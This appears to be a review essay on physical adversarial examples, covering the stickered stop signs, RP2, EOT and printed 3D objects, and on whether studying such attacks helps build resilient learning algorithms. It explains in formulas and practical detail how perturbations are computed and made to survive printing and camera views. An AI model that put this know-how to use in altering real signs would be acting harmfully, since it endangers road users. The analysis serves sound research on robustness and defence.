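# Adversarial examples in physical systems and the case for developing resilient learning algorithms

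## The argument and the terms it uses

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The best-known early ones were image files with slightly shifted pixel values, which people saw as the same picture but a neural network labelled differently. A physical adversarial example is a real object altered for the same purpose, such as a road sign with stickers on it, and it has to work through a camera or some other sensor. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) presents a stop sign of this kind that fooled a road-sign classifier. The abstract justifies such work by describing the study of these attacks on real objects as "an important step towards developing resilient learning algorithms".

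That sentence begins with "Therefore", and the reasoning before it is short. Neural networks are vulnerable to small changes in their input, new physical systems use them where safety is at stake, and so an attack could cause a dangerous situation. Written out in full, the argument needs four premises:

1. Neural networks now sit inside the control loops of physical machines such as cars, drones and robots.
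2. Adversarial examples survive physical conditions: printing, distance, angle, light and the camera itself.
3. The resulting errors can make the machine behave dangerously.
4. People need knowledge of such attacks to build learning algorithms that withstand them.

Eykholt and colleagues assert premises 1 and 3 and spend most of the paper on premise 2. The step from these premises to the conclusion depends on premise 4, which they argue for least.

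### An important step, or a precondition

The claim that studying attacks on real objects is an important step towards resilient learning algorithms is modest, since a step can be important without being the only way forward. To refute it, one would have to show that people who build defences gain little from such study. It is easily mistaken for the stronger claim that nobody will build resilient algorithms without studying physical attacks, which a single good defence built in ignorance of those attacks would refute. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the paper, comes close to the stronger claim when it states that "we need to evaluate the most powerful attacker" to inform defences that guarantee robustness.

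Certified defences, which come with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the output, give a reason to doubt the stronger claim. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes one called randomized smoothing, which returns the most likely answer when Gaussian noise is added to the input. The method needs no example of an attack, and the proof also covers attacks within the limit that nobody has invented yet. But somebody has to set the limit, and if people can tamper with real objects in ways that fall outside it, the car is still exposed even though the proof is sound. Studying physical attacks is one way to find out where the limit should be, which fits the modest claim.

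### Perturbations

Let $x$ be an ordinary input, say a photograph of a stop sign stored as numbers, let $y$ be its correct label, and let $f$ be the model. The attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$:

$$x' = x + \delta, \qquad \|\delta\| \leq \epsilon, \qquad f(x') \neq y$$

The norm $\|\delta\|$ measures the size of the change, and $\epsilon$ is the largest size the attacker may use. What counts as small depends on the norm. The $\ell_\infty$ norm limits each pixel separately. With $\epsilon = 16$ on the usual scale from 0 to 255, a pixel of brightness 100 may take any value from 84 to 116. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, went no higher than 16 in their camera experiments because people see such changes as slight noise, if they see them at all. The $\ell_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, and $\ell_0$ counts how many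 pixels differ.

Stickers fit this definition badly. A black sticker changes the pixels under it by a great deal and leaves the rest alone, so it is small only in the $\ell_0$ sense, as Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, remarked about the stickered stop signs. They also pointed out that shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel is a subtle change to a person and, for most pictures, a large one under any of these norms. (A perturbation that covers only one region, usually something printed and stuck on, goes by the name of adversarial patch.)

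A real object also puts two steps between the attacker's computer and the model. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, a survey of more than 100 studies, write them into the formula:

$$x' = x + \mathcal{R}(\mathcal{M}(\delta), c)$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the manufacturing step, such as printing on a printer that cannot reproduce every colour, and $\mathcal{R}$ is the sensor that captures the result under conditions $c$, such as distance, angle and light. They require that the result not look suspicious to people, instead of requiring a small norm. Their formula also makes premise 2 precise. The attacker needs a $\delta$ that still works after both steps, and for a moving car it must work across many values of $c$.

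An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, such as "yield" for a stop sign. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the label the attacker picked in advance, such as "speed limit 45". Kurakin and colleagues noted that an untargeted attack on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, may count as a success when it only swaps one breed of sled dog for another. With road signs, Evtimov and colleagues argued, even an untargeted success is a safety risk because the car no longer has the correct label.

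### Why an attack is also a measurement

The case for premise 4 rests largely on how hard it is to measure a model's worst behaviour. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give a common definition of robustness as a worst-case loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x' :\, \mathcal{D}(x,x') < \epsilon} L\big(f(x'), y\big)\right]$$

The loss $L$ is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the distance between the original and the altered input. For each ordinary input, one finds the highest loss that any change within the limit can cause, then averages these losses over inputs. An ordinary accuracy test doesn't require finding a maximum, so a few hundred or a few thousand samples are enough. The maximum is usually intractable to compute exactly, so researchers estimate it with an attack. A successful attack shows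 that the model is at least that weak, but if the attack fails, a better one may still exist.

Random testing is a poor substitute for adversarial search. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases. A tester who tries a million random cases has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, and so can hardly tell this system from one that never fails. An adversary who searches for the failure might find it. This argument holds even if nobody wants to crash a car. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) gives two motives for studying adversarial examples, defending against real attackers and understanding worst-case behaviour, and uses the self-driving car to illustrate the second.

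Developers also use attacks for adversarial training, in which they generate adversarial examples during training and add them to the data with their correct labels. In *Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks*, a blog post for general readers, Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues (2017) called this family of methods the most effective defence then known, and noted that it requires many adversarial examples, preferably computed on several models.

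None of this yet shows that the attacks have to be physical, since researchers might learn the same lessons more easily from faint noise in image files. Carlini and colleagues think that a model which fails against small, norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too, so the digital problem is worth solving. However, solving it does not imply success on the realistic problem. A model hardened against faint noise could still fail on a sticker, and research on physical attacks would add something of its own by studying such failures.

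### What the attacker knows

A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and is able to change. In a white-box attack the attacker knows everything about the model, including its internal parameters, and can therefore calculate which changes do the most harm. The simplest recipe, which Kurakin and colleagues call the fast method, takes one line:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big)$$

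$J$ is the model's loss. Its gradient shows, for each pixel, whether brightening or darkening it would raise the loss, and the attacker changes each pixel by $\epsilon$ in that direction.

In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the model's inner workings. At most they can submit inputs and see the outputs, and Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 such queries. A transfer attack is a black-box attack that needs no such queries. The attacker computes the adversarial example on a substitute model and then tries it on the target, which often makes the same mistake. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, for example, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) computed a stop-sign poster against one detector, YOLO v2, and then tested it on another, Faster R-CNN.

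The stop-sign team assumed a white-box attacker for two reasons. First, someone who can probe a system can usually build a similar model and develop attacks on that. Second, Kerckhoffs's principle, from cryptography, holds that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. Defences should be designed against the strongest adversary, because a defence that holds against a fully informed attacker also holds against a less informed one, but the reverse is not true. The principle allows some secrets, but according to Carlini and colleagues, they must be easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying the system, like an encryption key. Adding the same hidden numbers to every output fails that test because an attacker can find them by subtraction.

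An adaptive attack is designed to beat a particular defence, and Carlini and colleagues regard tests with any other kind of attack as being of very limited use. White-box testing has since become the usual practice because, as *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) explains, it allows the strongest attacks and so gives the most accurate measure of a defence.

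In the stop-sign work, the attacker knows the whole classifier but can change only the sign. They cannot edit the camera's pixels or tamper with the training data, and Evtimov and colleagues reasoned that anyone who could would already have enough control of the car to make stickers pointless. Vassilev and colleagues describe white-box assumptions as very strong and black-box attacks as the most practical kind. A white-box success in a laboratory shows that a weakness exists, which is what a defender wants to know under premise 4. It is much weaker evidence for premise 3, because it doesn't show whether a stranger at the roadside could find the same weakness in a commercial car.

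### From a label to a moving car

A classifier takes one image, normally cropped to a single object, and returns a label. A detector takes a whole scene and must locate and label every object in it. Given a street photograph, a classifier might return "car", while a detector would draw labeled boxes around two cars, a pedestrian and a stop sign.

Detectors are harder to fool. According to Eykholt and colleagues, YOLO v2 divides the picture into a 19 by 19 grid and proposes five boxes for each cell, or 1,805 in total. For each box, it estimates whether there is an object and which of 80 classes the object belongs to. In a hiding attack on a stop sign, the attacker must keep the sign's score below the detection threshold in every box, even as the car approaches and the sign moves from cell to cell. An appearing attack makes the detector report an object that does not exist.

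A car with such a detector is a cyber-physical system, which the US National Science Foundation (NSF) defines in *Cyber-Physical Systems (CPS)* as an engineered system that depends on the integration of computation with physical components. The camera feeds the network, the network's output feeds the controller, and the controller works the brakes. Researchers can therefore judge an attack at the component level, by whether one model's output was wrong, or at the system level, by what the whole vehicle did.

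The usual score, the attack success rate, is the share of trials in which the attack had its intended effect. Evtimov and colleagues counted only camera positions from which the classifier labelled the clean sign correctly, so that errors it makes anyway would not be attributed to the stickers. If the classifier labels the clean sign correctly in 20 photographs and gives the stickered sign the attacker's label in 15 of the matching ones, the rate is 75%. This rate measures the classifier alone, so it does not mean that three in four cars would fail to stop at the junction. Much of the dispute over premise 3 comes from reading it that way.

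### Robust and resilient

A robust model's output stays correct under a stated set of input changes. A resilient system stays safe, or recovers, even when one of its parts has been fooled. Suppose a car approaches a stop sign with stickers on it. If the network still outputs "stop", it is robust to those stickers. If the network outputs "speed limit 45" but the car brakes anyway because its map records a stop line there, the car is resilient even though the network is not robust.

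Official definitions distinguish resilience from robustness in roughly the same way. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of its framework for managing AI risk, lists "secure and resilient" as one characteristic of trustworthy AI. According to the NIST wording reproduced on the website myctrl.tools, resilient systems can withstand unexpected adverse events, or can "degrade safely and gracefully" when necessary. The framework takes its definition of robustness from an international standard, ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022. A guide by the law firm Metaverse Law, *Creating trustworthy AI and reducing liability with NIST’s AI Risk Management Framework*, quotes that definition as the ability to maintain a level of performance under a variety of circumstances.

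Researchers use these words more loosely. In the title of the 2018 stop-sign paper, "robust" describes the attacks, meaning that the stickers work from many distances and angles. Vassilev and colleagues write that stronger attacks during adversarial training produce a more "resilient" model, where "robust" would fit the definitions better. The phrase "resilient learning algorithms" is also ambiguous, because a learning algorithm is a component and resilience mostly belongs to the system around it. The phrase probably means algorithms that produce robust models. On that reading, premise 3 would fail for a car whose maker achieved resilience with maps, extra sensors and cautious control software while the network stayed as easy to fool as before, even though premise 2 held.

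### Which evidence bears on which premise

Premise 1 is a factual claim about what manufacturers build. Critics of the field accept it, including Gilmer and colleagues, who write that machine-learning models now inform how cars drive.

Testing premise 2 requires experiments with real objects and cameras, first on classifiers and then on detectors and other sensors. The premise was still disputed in 2017. Evtimov and colleagues cite one group that printed adversarial road signs and found them ineffective once the distance and angle changed, and another whose printed images kept working from different viewpoints. These experiments come first because without a positive result there would be no physical adversarial examples to study.

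Establishing premise 3 requires simulated driving, where a researcher can see whether a wrong label changes what the car does, and then tests on cars that people can buy. Success on a single model cannot establish it. Records of real events also matter, partly because of the objection that an attacker has easier means, such as knocking the sign over.

The relevant evidence for premise 4 is about defences, specifically whether models trained on physical attacks resist new ones and how much proofs can establish without examples of attacks. The research programmes and rules that followed the 2018 paper can show that funders and regulators accepted the argument, but not that its premises are true.

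## Experiments with printed and stickered signs

Until 2016, researchers who fooled neural networks with small perturbations fed the altered image files straight into the model. Nobody knew whether the perturbations would still work after the images were printed and photographed. To test this, Kurakin and colleagues printed altered pictures on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone and ran the photographs through the classifier.

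### Photographs of printed pictures

The team attacked Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, and compared the one-step fast method with two others. The basic iterative method takes many small steps, changing each pixel by one brightness level per step and keeping it within $\epsilon$ of its original value. The least-likely-class method also takes small steps, but towards the label to which the model assigns the lowest probability, so the model might classify a dog as an airplane.

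On image files, the small steps work much better. With $\epsilon = 16$, the least-likely-class method cut the model's accuracy to 1.0%, while the fast method left it at 36.3%. On paper the order reversed:

| Method ($\epsilon = 16$) | Accuracy on altered files | Accuracy on photos of altered prints | Accuracy on photos of clean prints | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% | 12.5% |
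| Basic iterative | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% | 40.4% |
| Least-likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% | 72.2% |

The destruction rate is the share of altered pictures that the model labels correctly after they are printed and photographed, counting only pictures it had labelled correctly when clean and wrongly when altered. For the least-likely-class method the rate was nearly three quarters, and the attack lowered the model's accuracy by only 11 points compared with clean prints. Kurakin and colleagues think the iterative methods depend on many pixels forming delicate patterns, which printing and photographing destroy, whereas the fast method's cruder pattern survives.

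A further result supports this explanation. The team repeated the experiment using only adversarial images that the model had misclassified with at least 80% confidence in digital form. The destruction rate fell to 5.1% for the fast method, as one would expect with such strong examples, but rose to 87.5% for the least-likely-class method. This rise suggests that the model's very high confidence came from fine detail that is lost in printing.

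An attacker using the fast method with $\epsilon = 16$ can expect the model's top answer to be wrong for about two thirds of the photographs, and the correct label to be missing from its top five for about one third. The model also got a fifth of the clean prints wrong, so the attack accounts for about 43 percentage points of the top-answer error rate.

The team obtained these numbers under conditions that favoured the attack. The camera pointed roughly straight at the page in normal indoor light, and each sheet had QR codes in its corners so software could find, straighten and crop the pictures to their original size. Each experiment used 102 pictures. However, the team did not adapt the perturbations to survive printing, so they regard their success rates as a lower bound on what a more specialised attack could reach. They also tested some of the prints on a phone app that ran a different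 model, and the app mislabelled them too. This was an early physical transfer attack, though only a demonstration.

To find out which part of the process undoes adversarial examples, the researchers applied simpler changes to 1,000 image files. Changing the brightness or contrast undid fewer than 5% of the examples made with the fast and basic iterative methods. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid up to 80–90% of the examples made with iterative methods. This suggests that faint noise may work poorly against road signs, because a distant sign covers few pixels and loses its fine detail.

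Kurakin and colleagues changed every pixel of the picture, including the background, but nobody can do that to the scenery behind a stop sign. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues came closer to altering a real object that same year in *Accessorize to a Crime*, a face-recognition experiment for which they printed patterned eyeglass frames. The perturbation had to stay within the frames but could be as strong as they liked, and they computed it over a set of photographs instead of a single one. But the people wearing the glasses faced the camera, whereas a car has less control over the angle from which it views a sign.

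### One perturbation for many views

A perturbation that works from one spot but fails a metre away is of little use against a moving car. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) addressed this with expectation over transformation (EOT), a method that includes changes of view in the calculation of the perturbation.

The attacker first chooses a distribution $T$ of transformations. Each transformation $t$ turns the thing the attacker controls into a picture that the classifier might receive, for instance by rotating it, shrinking it, darkening it or adding noise. The attacker then searches for one altered input $x'$ that works well on average over $T$:

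$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\Big[\log P\big(y^* \mid t(x')\big) - \lambda \,\big\|\text{LAB}(t(x')) - \text{LAB}(t(x))\big\|_2\Big]$$

$P(y^* \mid t(x'))$ is the probability that the model assigns to the attacker's target label $y^*$ after the transformation. The other term is the distance between the altered and original versions after the same transformation, measured in LAB, a colour space in which distance roughly matches how different two colours look to people. A larger $\lambda$ makes the perturbation fainter.

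The logarithm heavily penalizes views in which the attack fails outright, so the search avoids them even when that lowers the target label's probability in other views. Suppose there are only two views, from the front and from the side. Perturbation A gives the target label a probability of 0.99 from the front and 0.01 from the side, and perturbation B gives it 0.6 from both. The average logarithm is about −2.31 for A and −0.51 for B, so B scores much higher.

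Because nobody can compute the average over every possible view, the program draws a new batch of random transformations at each step, calculates which pixel changes would help across the batch, and makes a small change in that direction.

For flat images, Athalye and colleagues used rotations of up to 22.5 degrees in either direction, scaling from 0.9 to 1.4, shifts, noise and small changes in brightness. They made 1,000 adversarial images, each with a randomly chosen target label, and tested each under 1,000 new random transformations. On average, the model gave the target label 96.4% of the time and the correct label 0.9% of the time.

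Solid objects are harder to attack because the camera may view them from any side. The attacker controls the texture, meaning the colour pattern on the surface, and the transformation is the process of rendering the object in some pose. The attacker can optimise through this process because, for a fixed pose, each pixel of the rendered picture is a weighted sum of texture pixels plus a constant. The rendering is $Mx + b$, where $x$ is the texture, and the program recomputes $M$ and $b$ for every new pose. With ten 3D models and 20 target labels for each, the average success rate in simulation was 83.4%, but the rate varied widely and was much lower for some objects.

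They then had two of the objects 3D-printed. The printed colours were inaccurate and varied between prints, so they added random colour errors to $T$, along with camera noise and larger changes in lighting. The target label was "rifle" for the turtle and "espresso" for the baseball. In 100 photographs of the turtle from many sides, the classifier labelled it "rifle" in 82, gave another wrong label in 16 and labelled it correctly in 2. For the baseball, the counts were 59, 31 and 10. Many of the other wrong labels were close to the target, such as "revolver" for the turtle and "coffee" for the baseball. Ordinary prints of both objects were labelled correctly every time.

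This result supports premise 2 much more strongly than the printed pages did, because the objects stayed adversarial from nearly all sides. However, it covers only two objects, and the photographers walked around them instead of sampling viewpoints at random. The method also does not guarantee success for views outside $T$. In the calculation for the printed objects, the camera distance varied only between 2.5 and 3.0 units. When a car approaches a sign from 250 feet away and passes within 5 feet of it, its distance from the sign shrinks by a factor of 50.

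### How Robust Physical Perturbations works

Road signs were the subject of Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models*. They developed their algorithm, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), at about the same time as EOT, and it rests on a similar idea. The main difference is where the views come from. EOT generates all of them by computer, whereas an RP2 attacker goes out and photographs the sign. In the form that the team published in 2018, RP2 looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that minimises a sum of three terms:

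$$\underset{\delta}{\text{argmin}} \;\; \lambda \,\|M_x \cdot \delta\|_p \; + \; \text{NPS} \; + \; \mathbb{E}_{x_i \sim X^V}\, J\Big(f_\theta\big(x_i + T_i(M_x \cdot \delta)\big),\, y^*\Big)$$

The mask $M_x$ is a grid the size of the input image, with ones where the attacker may change the sign and zeros everywhere else. Multiplying the perturbation $\delta$ by the mask removes any change outside the permitted area, including changes to the background. The mask's shape also determines what the attack looks like. A mask that covers the whole octagon produces a poster resembling a faded stop sign, and a mask in the shape of letters produces something like graffiti.

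The norm penalty $\lambda \|M_x \cdot \delta\|_p$ keeps the change small, as measured by a norm the attacker chooses. Raising $\lambda$ makes the change subtler but usually weakens the attack. When the team attacked a "right turn" sign, for example, they let the algorithm alter only the arrow and raised $\lambda$ to keep the change discreet.

The expected loss is the term that makes the altered sign fool the model. $J$ is the loss between the model's output and the target label $y^*$, so it is low when the model classifies a stop sign as "speed limit 45". The loss is averaged over $X^V$, a set of views of the sign. Some are photographs of the real sign from various distances and angles and in different light. Others are synthetic, made by digitally cropping, brightening or distorting a photograph. The 2017 version used only photographs, 34 of them for the posters.

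$T_i$ is the alignment function. If the sign leans to one side in view $x_i$, $T_i$ tilts the perturbation by the same amount before the program adds it. Otherwise the program would test upright stickers on a tilted sign, which cannot happen when the stickers are attached and tilt with the sign.

That leaves NPS, the non-printability score, which the team took over from Sharif and colleagues. The search could easily settle on colours that no printer can produce, and the score makes such colours costly:

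$$\text{NPS} = \sum_{\hat{p} \,\in\, R(\delta)} \;\prod_{p' \in P} |\hat{p} - p'|$$

$P$ is the set of colours the printer can produce and $R(\delta)$ the set of colours the perturbation uses. For each colour in $R(\delta)$, one multiplies together its distances to all the colours in $P$. One then adds up these products.

Suppose a printer can produce only two greys, 0.0 (black) and 0.6. A perturbation that uses a grey of 0.5 scores $|0.5 - 0.0| \times |0.5 - 0.6| = 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.05$. A grey of 0.6 scores $0.6 \times 0 = 0$, because one exact match makes the product zero. White, at 1.0, scores $1.0 \times 0.4 = 0.4$, a large penalty that steers the search away from it. A perturbation that uses both 0.5 and 1.0 scores $0.05 + 0.4 = 0.45$. Scores from different printers aren't comparable, because each extra printable grey multiplies the product by another number that is at most 1.

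### From the formula to the stickers

The graffiti stickers, which spelled "LOVE HATE", worked less well than the poster. The team suspected that the letters covered parts of the sign that mattered little to the classifier. To find the parts that did matter, they ran RP2 with a mask over the whole sign and an $\ell_1$ penalty, which adds up the absolute size of all the changes and tends to concentrate them in a few places. Several small regions stood out. The team drew rectangular masks over those regions and ran the algorithm again, which produced the well-known solid black and white bars that they call abstract art.

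Some of the remaining work was manual. White bars on ordinary paper did not come out fully white in the photographs, so the team switched to photo paper, which reflects more light. The white also mixed with neighbouring colours when software shrank pictures taken from far away or at a steep angle, so the team cut all the stickers larger than the algorithm had specified. Evtimov and colleagues acknowledge that these adjustments led to the success rates they report. An attacker without access to the classifier would have found it harder to make these adjustments, because they could not have tested whether a larger sticker helped.

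### The stationary and drive-by tests

There was no accepted way to test a physical attack at the time, so the team proposed a method with two stages. One stage, a stationary test, uses 15 combinations of distance and angle. The camera views the sign from 0, 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees at 5 feet, from 0, 15 and 30 degrees at 10 feet, from 0 and 15 degrees at both 15 and 20 feet, and straight on at 25, 30 and 40 feet.

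For the drive-by test, the team fixed a phone to a car and filmed the approach from about 250 feet, at speeds between 0 and 20 mph. They then cropped every tenth frame to the sign and ran it through the classifier. Using every fifteenth frame made no significant difference.

The team attacked two classifiers. LISA-CNN recognises 17 kinds of US road sign and had 91% accuracy on its test images. GTSRB-CNN, a larger network, was trained on a German dataset in which the team had replaced the German stop signs with American ones, and had 95.7% accuracy. The target label was "speed limit 45" for LISA-CNN and "speed limit 80" for GTSRB-CNN.

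| Attack on a stop sign | Classifier | Stationary test | Drive-by test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster | LISA-CNN | 15 of 15 (100%) | 37 of 37 frames (100%) |
| Graffiti stickers | LISA-CNN | 10 of 15 (66.67%) | not run |
| Abstract stickers | LISA-CNN | 15 of 15 (100%) | 28 of 33 frames (84.8%) |
| Abstract stickers | GTSRB-CNN | 12 of 15 (80%) | 28 of 32 frames (87.5%) |

Both classifiers labelled the clean stop sign correctly in the comparison pictures, so the stickers and posters caused these errors. But the samples are small. An attack that works from 85% of such positions would still have about a 9% chance of succeeding 15 times out of 15.

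The graffiti stickers worked in every test from 15 feet or farther, and all five failures were at 10 feet or closer. With the abstract stickers, LISA-CNN often gave the correct label almost as much confidence as the wrong one. At 5 feet and 45 degrees, it gave "speed limit 45" a confidence of 0.37 and "stop" 0.31. GTSRB-CNN was more erratic. At 15 feet, it classified the sign as "speed limit 80" with 98% confidence from straight ahead, and as "stop" with 90% confidence from 15 degrees to the side.

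In the drive-by tests, the abstract stickers failed only in frames taken within about 5 feet of the sign. Evtimov and colleagues argue that this doesn't make the attack less serious, since a car that close has no time to react. That seems right for a car that has not already slowed down. But the same reasoning weakens part of their stationary test. They estimate that a car at 30 mph needs about 45 feet to stop, and the stationary pictures were taken from at most 40 feet away. At that speed, how the classifier labels the sign from farther away matters more, and only the drive-by videos cover those distances.

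### Would other classifiers have done better?

LISA-CNN is a small network that has three convolutional layers followed by one more layer and takes images of only 32 by 32 pixels. The team trained it because they knew of no public classifier for US signs. Both it and GTSRB-CNN still became standard targets. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), for example, starts from GTSRB-CNN. Its printed signs were much smaller than real ones because they had to fit on A4 paper.

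Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*, tested how much this choice of target matters. They trained eight network designs on both the US and the German data and attacked each with perturbations similar to RP2's. On image files, LISA-CNN's design was the easiest to fool, and two general-purpose networks, MobileNetv2 and ShuffleNetV2, largely resisted. They also printed stop signs for six of the trained models, pinned them to a white wall and moved a camera towards them. The inconspicuous version of the attack had a success rate of 100% on LISA-CNN and between 0% and 52% on the other five. The rate was only 1.71% on a model with LISA-CNN's small design trained on German signs, which suggests that the training data matters as much as the design.

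This seriously qualifies the 2018 results but doesn't invalidate them. Pavlitska and colleagues left out the photographs of the real sign that RP2 optimises over and relied on random digital changes, so part of the drop may come from a weaker attack. They also counted an attack as successful only if the model predicted the target class, so a model that classified every stop sign as "yield" would have given a success rate of 0% if the target was a different sign.

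In a physical test from August 2026, described in *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé stuck two printed RP2 bars on a real "speed limit 35" sign, covering about 19% of its surface. They had computed the bars against an older model and then tried them on four newer networks, making this a transfer attack. From four distances between 76 and 458 cm, the networks read the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases. When trained with a new method that uses no adversarial examples, the networks read it correctly in 12 of 16.

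So newer and larger classifiers still make mistakes on RP2 stickers designed for another model. Sixteen cases from four viewing distances, the furthest only about 15 feet, aren't enough to show how often this happens. But some of the physical perturbations did transfer between models, a possibility Evtimov and colleagues had left open.

### Cropping, light and onlookers

Before each classification, the stop-sign team cropped the picture to the sign by hand, so that it matched the pictures they had used to compute the attack. An automatic system would crop less precisely, so in the 2018 paper they repeated the abstract-sticker test with pseudo-random crops that kept most of the sign in the frame. Targeted success fell to 70% on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN. Untargeted success was 90% and 100%, respectively, so the models rarely classified the sign correctly.

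The driving conditions were also easy for the attacker. The track was straight, in a mostly empty parking lot, and a team member held the sign in position. Nothing blocked the camera's view. The lighting varied between indoor and natural, but nobody controlled it, so the results can't show how well the stickers would work at dusk or in the rain.

The team designed the stickers to look like ordinary vandalism and assumed that passers-by would ignore them. They had seen many defaced signs and think the assumption is reasonable, but they did not test it with observers and list it as an open question. The assumption matters for the threat model because stickers that people notice and report will soon be removed.

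In *Three Paper Thursday*, a guest post on a security blog, Shepherd objected that the team had altered both training sets without explaining how, which would make the experiment hard to reproduce. One of the RP2 researchers replied in the comments that they had released the attack code and the trained models, and that nobody needs the training data to repeat the attacks. The 2017 version also lists the main changes, including a limit of 500 training images per sign. The objection therefore does little to undermine the attack results, although it would matter to someone who wanted to retrain the classifiers from scratch.

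### Why physical noise is no defence

Evtimov and colleagues concluded from their results that "defenses should not rely on any such physical limitations" as inaccurate printed colours, camera blur and the movement of cars. In 2017 one could still hope that these limitations would prevent attacks, since Kurakin's strongest digital perturbations had mostly failed when printed.

The reasoning behind this is sound whatever the exact success rates. Noise defeats a perturbation computed without accounting for it, but an attacker who knows roughly what noise to expect can include it in the average, as both RP2 and EOT do, and search for a perturbation that works despite it. The same applies to defences that add noise on purpose. If a car's software randomly rotates or rescales each picture before classifying it, the attacker can add random rotations and rescalings to $T$. Athalye and colleagues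 report that this approach gets around several published defences of this kind.

Noise still constrains the attacker. A wider range of conditions generally requires a larger perturbation, and Athalye and colleagues point out that the search has limits. No perturbation can survive a transformation that replaces every pixel with a random value, although the stop sign would not survive it either. In practice, physical conditions force the attacker to use visible bars and posters instead of changes too faint to see. Evtimov and colleagues suggest that future defences might exploit these extra restrictions. That would be a reason to study physical attacks in particular, as premise 4 requires, but the stop-sign experiments did not include any defence.

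### From a wrong label to a crash

Public descriptions of this work were sometimes broader than the experiment. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Machine Learning Modules* (2017), a summary from the Tech Policy Lab, which one of the researchers co-directed, describes the question as whether an altered sign could fool "the computer of an autonomous vehicle". The tests involved no such computer. A person drove the car while a phone recorded video, and the team ran the classifier on the frames afterwards, so its output could not affect the driving.

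The experiment left out several things that a self-driving car has to do. The car has to detect the sign first, and the researchers never claimed that these stickers would fool a detector, though a dispute followed over whether they would. It also has to combine many frames into one decision. In the drive-by with abstract stickers, LISA-CNN classified 28 frames as "speed limit 45" and 5 as "stop". A car that followed the majority would drive on, and one that braked after a few consecutive "stop" frames might brake too late, since the correct frames came at the very end.

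A car with a map that shows the stop sign might still stop, but Evtimov and colleagues think cars can't rely on maps alone, because maps go out of date and roadworks bring temporary signs. Their work explicitly excludes the rest of the car's control system. Researchers later tested altered signs on complete driving systems, both in production cars and in simulation, as in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023).

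## Experiments on detectors, other sensors and models that read signs

The stop-sign team tested classifiers on cropped pictures, but a detector has to find the sign in a whole street scene. In 2017, four researchers at the University of Illinois argued that this difference matters greatly and that nobody had yet made a stop sign that fools a detector. Other groups have since attacked detectors, laser scanners, depth cameras and models that can read.

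### The Illinois objection

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, first tested the effect of distance. They photographed stop signs from the side window of a car, altered 100 of the pictures to fool the YOLO detector and printed the altered signs on A4 paper. They photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, which corresponds to a few metres on the road because the prints were smaller than real signs. They used L-BFGS, a search that usually succeeds with smaller changes, as well as the fast and iterative methods.

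| Printed sign | Detected by YOLO from 0.5 m | Detected by YOLO from 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 65% | 28% |
| Fast method | 57% | 29% |
| Iterative method | 29% | 27% |
| L-BFGS | 34% | 33% |

At 0.5 metres, the iterative perturbation cut the detection rate by more than half, but at 1.5 metres it made no real difference. Lu and colleagues concluded that a car would misread such a sign only from a small range of distances, so its controller would make the right decision most of the time.

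The row for clean signs weakens this conclusion, because a detector that misses 72% of ordinary signs is a poor stand-in for one in a car. The conclusion also rests on weak attacks, since the team computed each perturbation from a single picture, without the averaging over views that EOT and RP2 use. Distance did not always help the detector either. When they computed perturbations against a sign classifier instead, YOLO detected the fast-method prints 47% of the time from 0.5 metres and 7% from 1.5 metres. Those patterns were coarser, so they were easier to make out from farther away.

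By October 2017 the stop-sign team had published stickers that worked from many distances, and the Illinois group tested those too. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran two off-the-shelf detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the stop-sign team's pictures and videos. Both detected the signs with posters and stickers about as well as real signs. The researchers considered the effect too strong to need a significance test.

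### Why finding the sign matters

Their explanation is that a detector has to choose its own box around the sign and rarely gets it exactly right. The usual measure of a box is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that the predicted and true boxes share, divided by the area that they cover together:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{A_I}{A_U}$$

Lu and colleagues quote an accuracy score for YOLO that counts a box as correct if its IoU with the true box is at least 0.5. A box of the right size can be a third of a sign's width too far to the left and still pass, because the two boxes overlap by two thirds of a sign and together cover four thirds. A sticker computed for neatly cropped pictures may therefore appear in the wrong place within the box.

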